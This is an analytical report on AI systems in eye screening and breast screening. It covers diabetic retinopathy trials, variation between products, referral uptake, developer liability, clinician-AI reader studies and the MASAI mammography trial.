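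A second part of the software then looks for signs of damage, such as bulging vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. It combines these into a single result that states whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy. That category includes macular oedema and starts at the point where American guidelines recommend that a specialist consider treatment. LumineticsCore sends the result directly to the patient's electronic record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

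The clinic still has several decisions to make:

| Step | What the system does | What the clinic decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the test | Nothing | Whether the patient is eligible |
| Taking photographs | Checks their quality | Whether to retake them or use drops |
| Usable photographs | Issues the result | Nothing about the image itself |
| Unusable photographs | Reports that it cannot give a result | Whether to try again another day or refer the patient |
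| After a positive result | Nothing | How to explain it, arrange the referral and check that the patient went |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised IDx-DR only for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

### The 2018 trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites to test IDx-DR. Existing staff took the photographs for the AI after four hours of training. For the reference standard, professional photographers took a second set that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded it. The AI's result could therefore be counted as wrong because of disease that its own photographs did not show.

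Full results were available for 819 people. The AI flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The published sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% differ slightly from these counts because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model also corrected for the trial's recruitment of extra people at higher risk. Both figures exceeded their targets, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. However, the margin of error for sensitivity ranged from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target.

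Most of the 25 missed cases were less advanced. The AI flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, whereas the system in the rural Chinese study had graded some proliferative eyes as healthy. The trial AI's positive results were also far more reliable than those in breast screening. Among the 500 people the trial recruited without targeting those at higher risk, 97 had more than mild disease. At the published error rates, about seven in ten positive results in such a group would be correct.

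The AI gave no result for 33 people because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. A clinic that sent all 33 home would miss these ten as well as the 25 whom the AI wrongly cleared. The clinic's sensitivity would then be 83%, even though the AI had made no further mistakes.

A negative result also does not reliably rule out other eye diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the AI did not flag six of them. An eye doctor might have found these six cases in a full examination. The clinic therefore has to make sure patients do not mistake a retinopathy test for a general eye examination.

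The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, based partly on this trial. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

### Three cleared systems, and results that vary widely

Three companies now have FDA clearance for such a system: Digital Diagnostics for LumineticsCore, Eyenuk for EyeArt and AEYE Health for AEYE-DS. The newest published evidence is on AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in more than 1,200 patients, though AEYE Health staff were heavily involved in the paper.

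Clearance has not led to wide use. Jin and Grzybowski report in *AI: From Hype to Real-World Clinical Value* that American insurance claims for AI retinopathy screening have risen since 2021 but remain low relative to the number of eligible people. They name payment, the difficulty of introducing the systems at scale and poor links to referral as the main barriers. The maker of LumineticsCore reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, but that figure does not show how many patients they test.

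Choosing a system is difficult because products perform very differently on the same photographs. The review in Retinal Physician describes two comparisons, one of seven unnamed systems on images from American veterans and one of eight named systems in north-east London. *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (International Centre for Eye Health, 2026) compares four commercial systems on the same photographs from the Kilimanjaro region of Tanzania. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) compares three systems in northern India.

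| Place | Systems | Sensitivity, worst to best | Healthy cases wrongly flagged, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (veterans) | 7 | 51.0% to 85.9% | Not given in the review |
| North-east London | 8 | 83.7% to 98.7% | 4.3% to 61.4% |
| Kilimanjaro | 4 | 83.9% to 93.7% | 21.0% to 29.7% |
| Northern India | 3 | 59.7% to 97.7% | 4.0% to 85.8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The Indian figures cover any retinopathy, counted per eye, while the Tanzanian figures cover only people whose disease was serious enough to refer. The last column for London covers only people with no retinopathy. Within each row, though, the systems graded the same images, and their results differ too much for a buyer to treat the systems as interchangeable.

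The burden of a false alarm also depends on what happens after the AI flags an image. In the English model, a human grader checks every flagged image, so a false alarm adds a few minutes of grading. With an autonomous system, a false alarm sends the patient to an eye doctor.

The same product can perform differently in different places. EyeArt's sensitivity in its American clearance study was 95.5%. Karabeg, Petrovski and colleagues (2025), in *Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI Grading*, tested it on 247 eyes in Oslo and found a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 83.0%. Going by the paper's percentages, the AI flagged about 63 eyes, and the human graders thought 26 of those needed referral. Karabeg and colleagues suggest that the camera partly explains the results, because EyeArt had not yet been validated for one of the two models they used. The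 FDA ties the software to a specific camera, but European rules let a clinic use any camera.

### The Indian comparison

Duggal and colleagues ran their study to choose a system for public clinics. They invited five companies to grade photographs that an optometrist had taken with a low-cost camera in and around Chandigarh. One company declined. Another, whose system had FDA approval, left after an interim analysis showed low specificity. FDA approval is therefore not proof that a system will work with a different camera and different patients.

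The remaining three systems graded 500 eyes of 250 people with diabetes. Human graders found retinopathy in 133 of the eyes. One system flagged 446, and its specificity was 14%. The abstract reports sensitivities of 60% to 80%, but the discussion gives a maximum of 97.7%, which fits a system that flags nearly every eye. A clinic that compared only sensitivity would have chosen that system, the least useful of the three.

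Duggal and colleagues chose the system with the highest specificity, 96%, although it missed 42 of the 133 diseased eyes. The company spent four months adapting it, and the team then tried it on 343 patients at a health centre in Punjab. They report a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for any retinopathy in these patients. The two figures appear to be swapped, because the AI flagged only 124 eyes while the graders found disease in 189, so it cannot have detected nearly all of them. If so, the AI found about 65% of the diseased eyes and wrongly flagged almost none of the healthy ones.

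The AI did better on disease serious enough to refer, with a sensitivity of 78.9%, but found only about a quarter of the eyes with macular oedema. Its image quality check was weaker still. Human graders could not read the photographs of 50 eyes, 21 of which had cataract, but the AI accepted and graded the photographs of 46 of them. In an autonomous service, those patients would have received an ordinary result, with no warning that the photograph was unreadable.

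### When there is no usable photograph

A stricter quality check creates a different problem by rejecting more images. Thailand's national screening programme tried a real-time AI system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives its sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy as 91.4% and its specificity as 95.4%, which are strong figures for routine clinics. But according to Retinal Physician, the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images for poor quality, and bad lighting, slow connections and disrupted routines affected the service.

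When the AI rejects a photograph, the nurse or technician who took it has no good option. Retaking it holds up the queue. A hospital referral may make the patient miss a day's work for an eye that turns out to be healthy, and sending the patient home leaves any disease undetected. If a clinic refers everyone with a rejected image, the AI's published specificity no longer indicates how many people will travel unnecessarily.

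Screening can leave many people without a readable photograph. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested a smartphone-based system without pupil-widening drops at a hospital in Liberia. It found ten of 11 people with referable retinopathy and wrongly flagged only four of 1,187 others. But these figures exclude everyone without a readable photograph of at least one eye. Of the 80 participants who already knew they had diabetes, 28 (35%) were excluded for this reason, while only eight had photographs showing referable disease. Following up the 28 would therefore take far more appointments than following up the eight. Another 232 people had already been excluded from the analysis because cataract or another eye condition made imaging impossible.

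In Thailand, retina specialists checked the AI's output, a safeguard that clinics using autonomous AI lack. Zhang and colleagues describe a cheaper arrangement in one health system, where specialists reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged or could not read. Together, the AI and the specialists reached a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 98.2%. These specialists can help patients whose photographs the AI cannot read but, as in the AVIRI trial, not those whom it wrongly clears.

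Primary care doctors can also make the decision themselves with an AI's help. In a Chinese study of the assistive system DeepDR-LLM, also summarised by Zhang and colleagues, doctors using the AI judged referable retinopathy correctly 92.3% of the time, against 81.0% for doctors without it. This is evidence that doctors decided better with the AI, not just that they agreed with it, but it comes from one centre and compares different groups of patients.

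### Getting patients to an eye doctor

Screening protects sight only if people with disease get treatment. Three randomised trials have tested whether an immediate AI result makes them more likely to see a specialist.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial, which enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. One group had an AI eye examination during a clinic visit. The other got a referral to an eye doctor and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. The gap is so large partly because the AI group did not have to make a separate trip for the examination.

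The trial's second result should be read with care, because it compares people with an abnormal AI result to the whole control group. Wolf and colleagues report that 16 of the 25 people with an abnormal result (64%) went on to see an eye doctor, against 22% of controls. That 22% is the same 18 people as before, who saw an eye doctor for any reason, and none of them turned out to have diabetic eye disease. Across the whole of each group, almost the same proportion saw an eye doctor, 16 of 81 in the AI group and 18 of 82 in the control group.

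The groups differed in who made the visits. In the AI group, it was people with a positive result, although many of those results were probably wrong. Judged against a retina specialist's review of the images, the AI had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which imply that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false positives. The trial also used the system in people under 22, for whom the FDA has not cleared it.

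The Rwandan trial, RAIDERS, made a fairer comparison because the AI had flagged everyone in both groups. According to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, the AI flagged 275 of the 827 people screened. The immediate group got their results from the AI at once, while the delayed group got theirs later, after a human had graded the images. In the immediate group, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% in the delayed group. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

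A larger trial in Tanzania, involving 2,378 people, found a bigger effect. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* gives the results for those with referable disease. Of those who received an immediate AI result and counselling in person, 35.9% attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of those who received the standard service, in which patients got their results by phone weeks later. Those who attended after AI screening took an average of 10.9 days to do so, compared with 36.9 days under the standard service.

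| Trial | Who was counted | Immediate AI result | Usual service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS (United States) | AI group: people with an abnormal result; usual service: everyone | 64% | 22% |
| RAIDERS (Rwanda) | People whom the AI had flagged | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| Tanzania | People with referable disease | 35.9% | 18.2% |

The gains in Rwanda and Tanzania came from giving patients an answer, and in Tanzania a conversation, before they left the clinic, not from the AI's accuracy. A human grader on site could in principle do the same, but few clinics have one. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, a meta-analysis of six studies, reaches a similar conclusion. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI-assisted screening, and the effect was greatest where clinics had switched from referring everyone to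 referring only those who needed it.

Even with these gains, nearly half of the flagged patients in Rwanda and almost two-thirds of those with disease in Tanzania did not attend. Attendance can be even lower without an organised effort to bring people in. In the Punjab study, only nine of 64 referred patients are known to have gone, and five of the nine went to places that had no eye care. Patients most often said they had not gone because of the harvest.

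### What the developer's promise covers

When an autonomous system wrongly clears a patient, the doctor who ordered the test, like the optometrist in the AVIRI trial, has not judged the photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues note that many primary care clinicians may not feel comfortable evaluating a retina. The developer chose the threshold for a positive result and can change the software, so it is the more natural party to pay.

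The maker of IDx-DR has accepted this reasoning, at least in part. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer assumes contractual liability for the system in place of the clinician. The review calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional", so a clinic that buys a different product may not get the same promise.

The company's liability is contractual, so what it covers depends on the wording of each agreement. A contract can require the company to cover the clinic's losses, but the patient has not signed it and may still sue the clinic for malpractice. The clinic would then have to recover the money from the company, which may be unable to pay.

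The company's promise is strongest when staff have tested an eligible patient with the right camera and good photographs, and the AI has still given the wrong answer. Even then, the clinic's protection depends on the wording. A system with a sensitivity of 87% will miss 13 in every 100 people with disease even when it works as described. If the company has promised to cover only malfunctions, it could argue that an ordinary miss is not one. A promise to cover every wrong result would protect the clinic much more.

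A developer has little reason to accept liability when a clinic chooses to use the system outside the conditions of its FDA authorisation, for example by testing a 16-year-old, someone who already has retinopathy, or a patient photographed with an unapproved camera. The same is true if a patient complains of blurred vision and a doctor relies on a negative result to reassure them instead of arranging the full examination they need.

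Responsibility for poor images depends on whether the software detects them. If it reports that it cannot give a result, it has worked correctly, and the clinic has to arrange another examination. If it issues a negative result from an unreadable photograph, as the system in Punjab could have done for dozens of eyes, the fault lies in the product's quality check, and the staff have no reason to doubt the result. To prove this later, the clinic needs to have kept the photographs.

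The developer's promise about results doesn't cover missed follow-up, where the AI was right but the patient still went untreated. Missed follow-up is also the largest of these problems. Suppose 1,000 people with referable disease have the test, all with usable photographs. At the sensitivity found in the 2018 trial, the AI would correctly flag 872 of them and wrongly clear 128. At the attendance rate in ACCESS, the highest in the three trials, 314 of the 872 would never reach an eye doctor. At the Tanzanian rate, 559 would not. Not every absence is the clinic's fault, but only the clinic is in a position to telephone the patient, and the developer's promise gives it no financial reason to do so.

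## Glaucoma and macular disease: clinicians with AI compared with AI alone

In experiments on glaucoma and macular disease, clinicians generally made better decisions with an AI's advice than without it, but in several of them the clinicians would have scored even higher by copying every answer the AI gave. These results only partly support the usual argument for keeping a clinician in charge, which is that the clinician will catch the AI's mistakes.

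Glaucoma gradually destroys the optic nerve, often without symptoms until late, and the lost sight does not come back. Macular disease damages the centre of the retina, which people need for reading and recognising faces. An optometrist or general physician may be the first to see patients with either disease, and must then decide which of them need a specialist and how soon.

### Glaucoma referrals

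In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 87 optometrists each assessed 20 patient records in an online experiment. Each record contained the patient's age, eye pressure, sharpness of vision, a visual field test and a scan of the nerve fibres. For each patient, the optometrists chose between referral to a glaucoma specialist within three months, referral in three to 12 months, and no referral for now. An answer counted as correct if it matched the timing of the patient's glaucoma surgery, or the absence of surgery.

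Each optometrist judged five records unaided and then five with each of three versions of the AI's advice. One version gave only the recommendation. Another added the three measurements that had influenced the recommendation most. The last added a scorecard, in which each measurement raises or lowers a starting score. In one patient's scorecard from the paper, the score starts at 470, loses 128 points over five measurements and ends at 342, below the cut-off of 395 for an urgent referral.

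| | No AI | Recommendation only | With top three measurements | With scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 51% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Followed the AI, all records | – | 72% | 78% | 79% |
| Followed the AI when it was right (calculated) | – | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Median time per record | 35 seconds | 28 seconds | 33 seconds | 33 seconds |

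Across all three versions, accuracy was 59.9% with the AI and 50.8% without it. Practice may explain part of that gain, because everyone assessed records without the AI first.

The AI alone was right 80% of the time because the team chose the records so that it was right on four in every set of five. The comparison therefore shows how well optometrists used AI advice of known accuracy, not how good the AI is. On a separate set of patients, the two underlying models were right 77% and 71% of the time. The more accurate model recognised only 35% of the eyes that needed surgery within three months, while the other recognised 69%. Most eyes in that set did not need surgery, so a model could achieve high accuracy by rarely predicting it.

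With all three versions, the optometrists followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions, so there is no clear evidence that the explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. Listing the top three measurements may have done harm, since 92% of optometrists followed the wrong recommendation with the list, compared with 77% with no explanation. Gomez and colleagues advise caution because each optometrist saw only one wrong recommendation per version. A list of influential measurements shows what the model relied on, but it can look just as plausible when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

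The AI made large errors in this experiment, advising no referral for a patient who needed surgery within three months, or an urgent referral for one who needed no surgery. An optometrist who doubted the advice and chose the middle option was therefore still wrong. The published averages imply that when the AI erred, optometrists found the right answer about 7% of the time without an explanation and almost never with one.

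Asked whether they had integrated the AI's advice into their decisions, the participants gave average ratings of 2.67 to 2.83 on a five-point scale, below the neutral midpoint of 3. Yet their decisions matched the AI's in more than seven cases out of ten. Some of those matches were coincidence, because the optometrists were right about half the time unaided and would often have agreed with a correct AI anyway. But they also reported using the advice more with the scorecard than with the top three measurements, although they followed it almost equally often (79% and 78%). After a missed case, a clinician's own account of how much the software influenced the decision would be weak evidence.

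More than half of the participants liked the scorecard version best, and only 2.3% preferred the bare recommendation. The scorecard also reduced the share of patients whose urgency they overstated, from 49% unaided to 38%, which helps where specialists are scarce. The scoring slightly exaggerates how often they overstated urgency, because it marked optometrists wrong for referring patients who needed a glaucoma specialist but not an operation.

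### What an override has to achieve

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no referral decisions, and a clinician overrides 20 of the 100 at random. About 16 of those overrides will replace a right decision with a wrong one, and about four will correct an error, so accuracy will drop from 80% to about 68%.

If *a* is the AI's accuracy and *r* the share of its recommendations that the clinician overrides at random, then

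accuracy after overriding = a − r(2a − 1)

As long as the AI is right more than half the time, every random override lowers the expected score. To raise it, the clinician has to reject wrong advice much more often than right advice. With *w* as the share of wrong recommendations overridden and *v* as the share of right ones, the team beats the AI alone only if

w / v > a / (1 − a)

If the AI is 80% accurate, a clinician must override its wrong recommendations at more than four times the rate of its right ones to be more accurate than the AI alone. For example, a clinician who overrides 10% of the right recommendations loses eight correct decisions out of 100, and must override more than 40% of the wrong ones to more than make up for them. At 95% accuracy, the ratio must exceed 19. With three or more options the task is harder still, because rejecting a wrong answer does not guarantee finding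 the right one. The glaucoma optometrists overrode between 22% and 29% of right recommendations but only 8% to 23% of wrong ones, so they were more likely to override the AI when it was right.

This arithmetic gives all errors equal weight, but in screening some errors are worse than others. A clinician may reasonably accept several unnecessary referrals to catch one patient whom the AI has wrongly cleared. Where most flags are false, as in breast screening, overriding flags at random would raise accuracy but leave ill people without a referral.

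### Ambiguous advice at Moorfields

Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, chose cases in which overriding the AI ought to improve the diagnosis. Thirty optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London each diagnosed 30 patients, mainly from optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina's layers in cross-section. They had no AI for ten of the patients. For another ten, they saw the probability the AI gave to each possible diagnosis. For the last ten, they also saw a coloured overlay marking the features the AI had detected.

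The team deliberately chose difficult cases. The AI contradicted the reference standard in 20% of them and rated more than one diagnosis as likely in another 40%. Its diagnosis was right in 70% of the cases that the optometrists saw with AI, far below its usual performance, and nobody told them how accurate it was. The optometrists were right 81% of the time without the AI, 75% with its diagnosis, and 68% with both its diagnosis and the overlay.

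These clinicians did better than the AI before they saw its advice, and the advice lowered their performance. The drop from 81% to 75% is no longer statistically significant if the three cases of epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of scar-like tissue on the retina, are excluded. When an optometrist and the AI were both wrong, they usually gave the same wrong diagnosis (58 of 65 times without the overlay and 53 of 60 with it).

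The figures below give the results of both experiments as overrides, rounded and per 100 decisions. The glaucoma figures are calculated from the published averages.

| Advice shown | AI alone right | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers rejected | Clinicians with AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma: recommendation only | 80 | 1 | 23 | 58 |
| Glaucoma: top three measurements | 80 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
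| Glaucoma: scorecard | 80 | 0 | 18 | 62 |
| OCT: diagnosis | 70 | 8 | 4 | 75 |
| OCT: diagnosis and overlay | 70 | 10 | 12 | 68 |

When the Moorfields optometrists saw only the AI's diagnosis, they corrected 25 of its errors in 300 decisions and rejected 11 of its correct answers, so they were more accurate than the AI. When they also saw the overlay, they corrected 30 errors but rejected 36 correct answers.

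In one case, the overlay coloured in faint traces of a membrane in a healthy eye, and seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed an epiretinal membrane, although the AI's diagnosis was "normal". On a matched scan without the overlay, 29 of the 30 called the eye normal. In another case, the overlay marked small pockets of possible fluid, and 11 optometrists diagnosed the wet form of macular degeneration, although the AI's diagnosis and the reference standard were both the dry form. The people who labelled the overlay's training scans had marked every trace of a feature, whether or not it mattered to the patient.

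Even so, the optometrists in the Moorfields study reported more trust in the AI when they saw the overlay, though they agreed with it less. In the glaucoma experiment, by contrast, explanations kept people closer to the AI's advice. Neither kind of explanation helped clinicians work out which advice to reject, and a buyer will not discover this by asking users whether they find the explanations helpful.

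Some of the Moorfields "errors" are debatable. Carmichael and colleagues accept that both "normal" and "epiretinal membrane" can be reasonable labels for an eye with a trace of membrane.

### Macular degeneration over four rounds

Age-related macular degeneration begins with deposits under the retina, called drusen, and changes in pigment. Clinicians grade each eye for drusen, pigment changes and late disease, then combine the grades into a severity level from 0 to 5.

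In *AI Workflow, External Validation, and Development in Eye Disease Diagnosis* (Chen, Keenan and colleagues, 2025), 24 ophthalmologists from 12 institutions graded photographs of 240 patients, 40 at each level. In each round, every clinician graded one batch of patients alone and another with the AI, and after two rounds they had each graded every patient once. After a month's break, the team shuffled and renumbered the patients, and the clinicians graded them again over two more rounds, using the AI for the patients they had first graded alone and working alone on the rest. The order of the aided and unaided batches also alternated, which makes practice a less likely explanation for the gain than in the glaucoma experiment.

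The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two shares: how many of the patients placed at a level belong there, and how many of those who belong there the clinician found. A perfect score is 100. The average for overall severity rose from 37.7 unaided to 45.5 with the AI, and 23 of the 24 clinicians improved. The AI alone scored 47.6. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Accountable AI in Eye Disease Diagnosis* (Chen, Keenan and colleagues, 2024), breaks the comparison down:

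| What the clinicians graded | Unaided | With AI | Clinicians with AI who scored below the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall severity | 37.7 | 45.5 | 19 of 24 |
| Drusen | 59.8 | 66.2 | 17 of 24 |
| Pigment changes | 68.1 | 75.0 | 19 of 24 |
| Late disease | 57.0 | 61.3 | At most 6 of 24 |

The last row shows the opposite result. Eighteen of the 24 clinicians did better than the AI alone at recognising late disease, the stage that does the most damage to sight. A clinic mainly concerned with finding these patients would have good reason to keep the clinician. The AI also helped least with this task. Only 15 of the 24 clinicians improved with it, and chance could explain the average gain.

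The AI leads on overall severity by only about two points, and its score has a margin of error from 31 to 64. It also had an advantage because the test patients came from the same long-running American study that had supplied its training photographs. On photographs from Singapore, the same AI scored 39.0, and it needed further training on more than 39,000 American photographs to reach 52.4. No clinicians graded the Singapore patients, so it is unknown whether they would have scored higher than the AI there.

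The time savings also shrank. In the first round, clinicians took 39.8 seconds per patient unaided and 10.3 seconds less with the AI. For the later rounds, the published abstract reports a saving of 6.9 to 8.6 seconds, and the earlier version reports 1.7 to 3.3 seconds. The low end of each range plus the high end of the other comes to about 10.3 seconds, which suggests that the abstract's figures are how much the saving shrank. By then, practice had made unaided clinicians 12 to 14 seconds faster.

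### Physicians from outside eye care

Physicians without specialist training have more to gain from an AI, and more to lose by rejecting its advice. Kim and Song (2025), in *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians*, asked two endocrinologists, a rheumatologist and a surgeon to diagnose 500 retinal photographs from a hospital's health checks in Seoul. The four worked unaided first, and with an AI after a gap of at least six weeks. Their average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 64.7%, while the AI alone reached 84.5%. (The abstract gives a rise from 82.8% to 91.1%, but those figures match one physician's results for macular degeneration.)

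On these numbers, a physician who copied the AI would have gained about 40 points instead of 21, but would have misclassified most healthy eyes. The published error counts imply that the collection held about 43 normal photographs and that the AI labelled only four of them normal. The physicians recognised about 25 of the 43 unaided, but only about 20 with the AI. This barely affected overall accuracy because the collection contained few healthy eyes, but most eyes in a screening programme are healthy.

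The AI very probably helped all four physicians, but the size of their gain is also uncertain. For one of them, the paper reports that 237 cases improved and 36 worsened. That is a net gain of 201 out of 500 photographs, or about 40 percentage points, but the same table gives 20.9.

### What a reader study leaves out

Clinicians can reasonably object that these comparisons remove much of what they would use to decide when to override the AI. A reader study gives them a photograph or a page of measurements. In a clinic, they can also ask about symptoms and family history, repeat a doubtful test, examine the eye and look up last year's results. They also know that a real patient will live with the decision, which may make them more careful or more inclined to refer. The optometrists in the glaucoma experiment said they wanted to know the patient's medicines, highest recorded eye pressure and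 target pressure. The ophthalmologists who had to find cataract in retinal photographs were at a similar disadvantage.

The reply is strongest against using these studies to justify removing the clinician, but it is not evidence that clinicians beat the AI in practice. Extra information improves the joint decision only if it makes the clinician better at rejecting the AI's wrong advice while keeping its correct advice. For example, a sudden drop in a patient's vision might lead the clinician to reject the AI's finding that a scan is normal. A patient's history can also mislead the clinician, and developers can give an AI much of the same information.

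*PAIR* (Fong, Wong and colleagues), a study at an eye clinic in Kuala Lumpur, shows how hard the question is to settle. It tested PathFinder, an AI built into an OCT scanner that marks suspicious areas as the clinician reviews the scan. Three doctors who were not retina specialists used it on scans of 202 patients, with access to the patients' full clinical details. Three retina specialists judged the same scans without the AI or any details about the patients, and their majority view was the reference standard.

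| Agreement (Cohen's kappa) with the specialists' majority view | Diagnosis | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Doctor 2 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Doctor 3 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

All three doctors agreed with the specialists less about referral than about diagnosis. Doctor 3's disagreements were partly diagnostic. This doctor identified 14 macular holes that the specialists classed as other conditions, despite being "very confident" in 96% of cases. Doctor 2 seems to have relied heavily on patients' vision, and was more likely to disagree with the specialists about patients who could still see well. This might be sensible, since a membrane that does not affect sight may not need a specialist yet, but it might also delay care for early disease, as Fong and colleagues worry. The study cannot be used to tell which is true, because the specialists who set the standard did not know how well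 any of the patients could see. The specialists also agreed only moderately with each other about referral (kappa = 0.47).

Nor can the study show whether PathFinder helped, since the doctors never worked without it and nobody scored the software alone.

The best evidence from actual care is a randomised trial of EyeFM, an AI trained on 14.5 million eye images and paired clinical text. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025 as *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance*. Ashraf, Adams and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology*. At a screening centre in China, 16 ophthalmologists were randomly assigned to work with or without EyeFM and assessed 668 people at high risk of retinal disease. An expert panel supplied the reference standard.

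| | With EyeFM | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Patients who followed self-management advice | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Patients who followed referral advice | 33.7% | 20.2% |

Referral decisions improved as well, from 80% to 92% according to Trinoskey, in *Clinical trial shows "eye care copilot" can improve retinal disease diagnoses*, an article from Ohio State University, whose clinicians took part in the research. (The article says that the trial randomised 44 ophthalmologists. Ashraf and colleagues place those 44 in separate reader studies.)

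A gain of nearly 17 points in diagnosis is large, and it came from real patients, which answers part of the objection to reader studies. But each group had only eight ophthalmologists, so if one group happened to contain better diagnosticians, the number of patients would not correct for it. The trial had a single centre and did not track the patients' sight. Two-thirds of those in the EyeFM group who received referral advice did not act on it. Because the trial compared doctors with EyeFM to doctors without it, a clinic cannot tell from the 92.2% whether the doctors did better than EyeFM would have alone.

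In an analysis after the trial, the ophthalmologists were more accurate at confirming that an eye was normal, and EyeFM was better at detecting abnormalities. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a clinician who overrides the AI is more likely to be right when it has flagged an eye that looks healthy than when it has cleared one that looks diseased. Kim and Song's physicians would have needed to override the AI's flags on normal photographs, but they were worse at recognizing those photographs as normal after seeing the AI's labels than before.

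## Breast screening: the MASAI trial and AI triage

Breast screening offers much stronger evidence than eye care on whether clinicians decide better with AI help. The EyeFM trial in eye care assessed 668 people, while the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In MASAI's AI group, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the radiologists could see the score while reading.

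### From two readers to one

European guidelines recommend double reading to keep sensitivity high, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In Germany, two radiologists read each set of images independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference and recall the woman only if the suspicion remains.

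The second reader is there to catch what the first misses, but nearly all the images show no cancer. Radiologists in MASAI's control group, who used ordinary double reading, made 109,692 readings and found 262 cancers, or about one for every 420 readings.

In the AI group, Transpara, a commercial system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The company had set the scale so that each score would cover about a tenth of examinations.

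| Score | Radiologists reading | Marks on suspicious areas | Special instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No | None |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes | None |
| 10 | Two | Yes | None |
| 10, highest 1% of risk ("10H") | Two | Yes | Recall, unless the finding is an obvious false alarm |

The score appeared in the radiologist's worklist and beside the images. The marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had finished reading the case and switched them on. The radiologist could then clear the woman, recall her or send the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists made a joint decision. The AI could not clear or recall anyone. It failed to produce a score in 368 examinations, and two readers assessed those images as usual.

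### More cancers from fewer readings

The table combines results from Hernström and colleagues with those from the follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
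| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women than in the control group and found 76 more cancers. Screening programmes rarely gain so much sensitivity with almost no increase in false alarms.

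The 44% reduction is in readings, not hours. Most of the readings saved were second readings of images with lower scores, which probably take less time than average. In the German study PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that a different AI had tagged as normal, and 30 seconds on those it had not classified.

MASAI also tested three changes together. Images in the AI group were sorted by score, read by radiologists who knew the score, and marked by the software, so the trial cannot show how much each change contributed.

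### Interval cancers and the "12% reduction"

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens. Without a second reader, more cancers might have been missed in most examinations, so the team aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in the interval cancer rate. This is called a non-inferiority test because it is meant only to show that the new method is not much worse than the old one.

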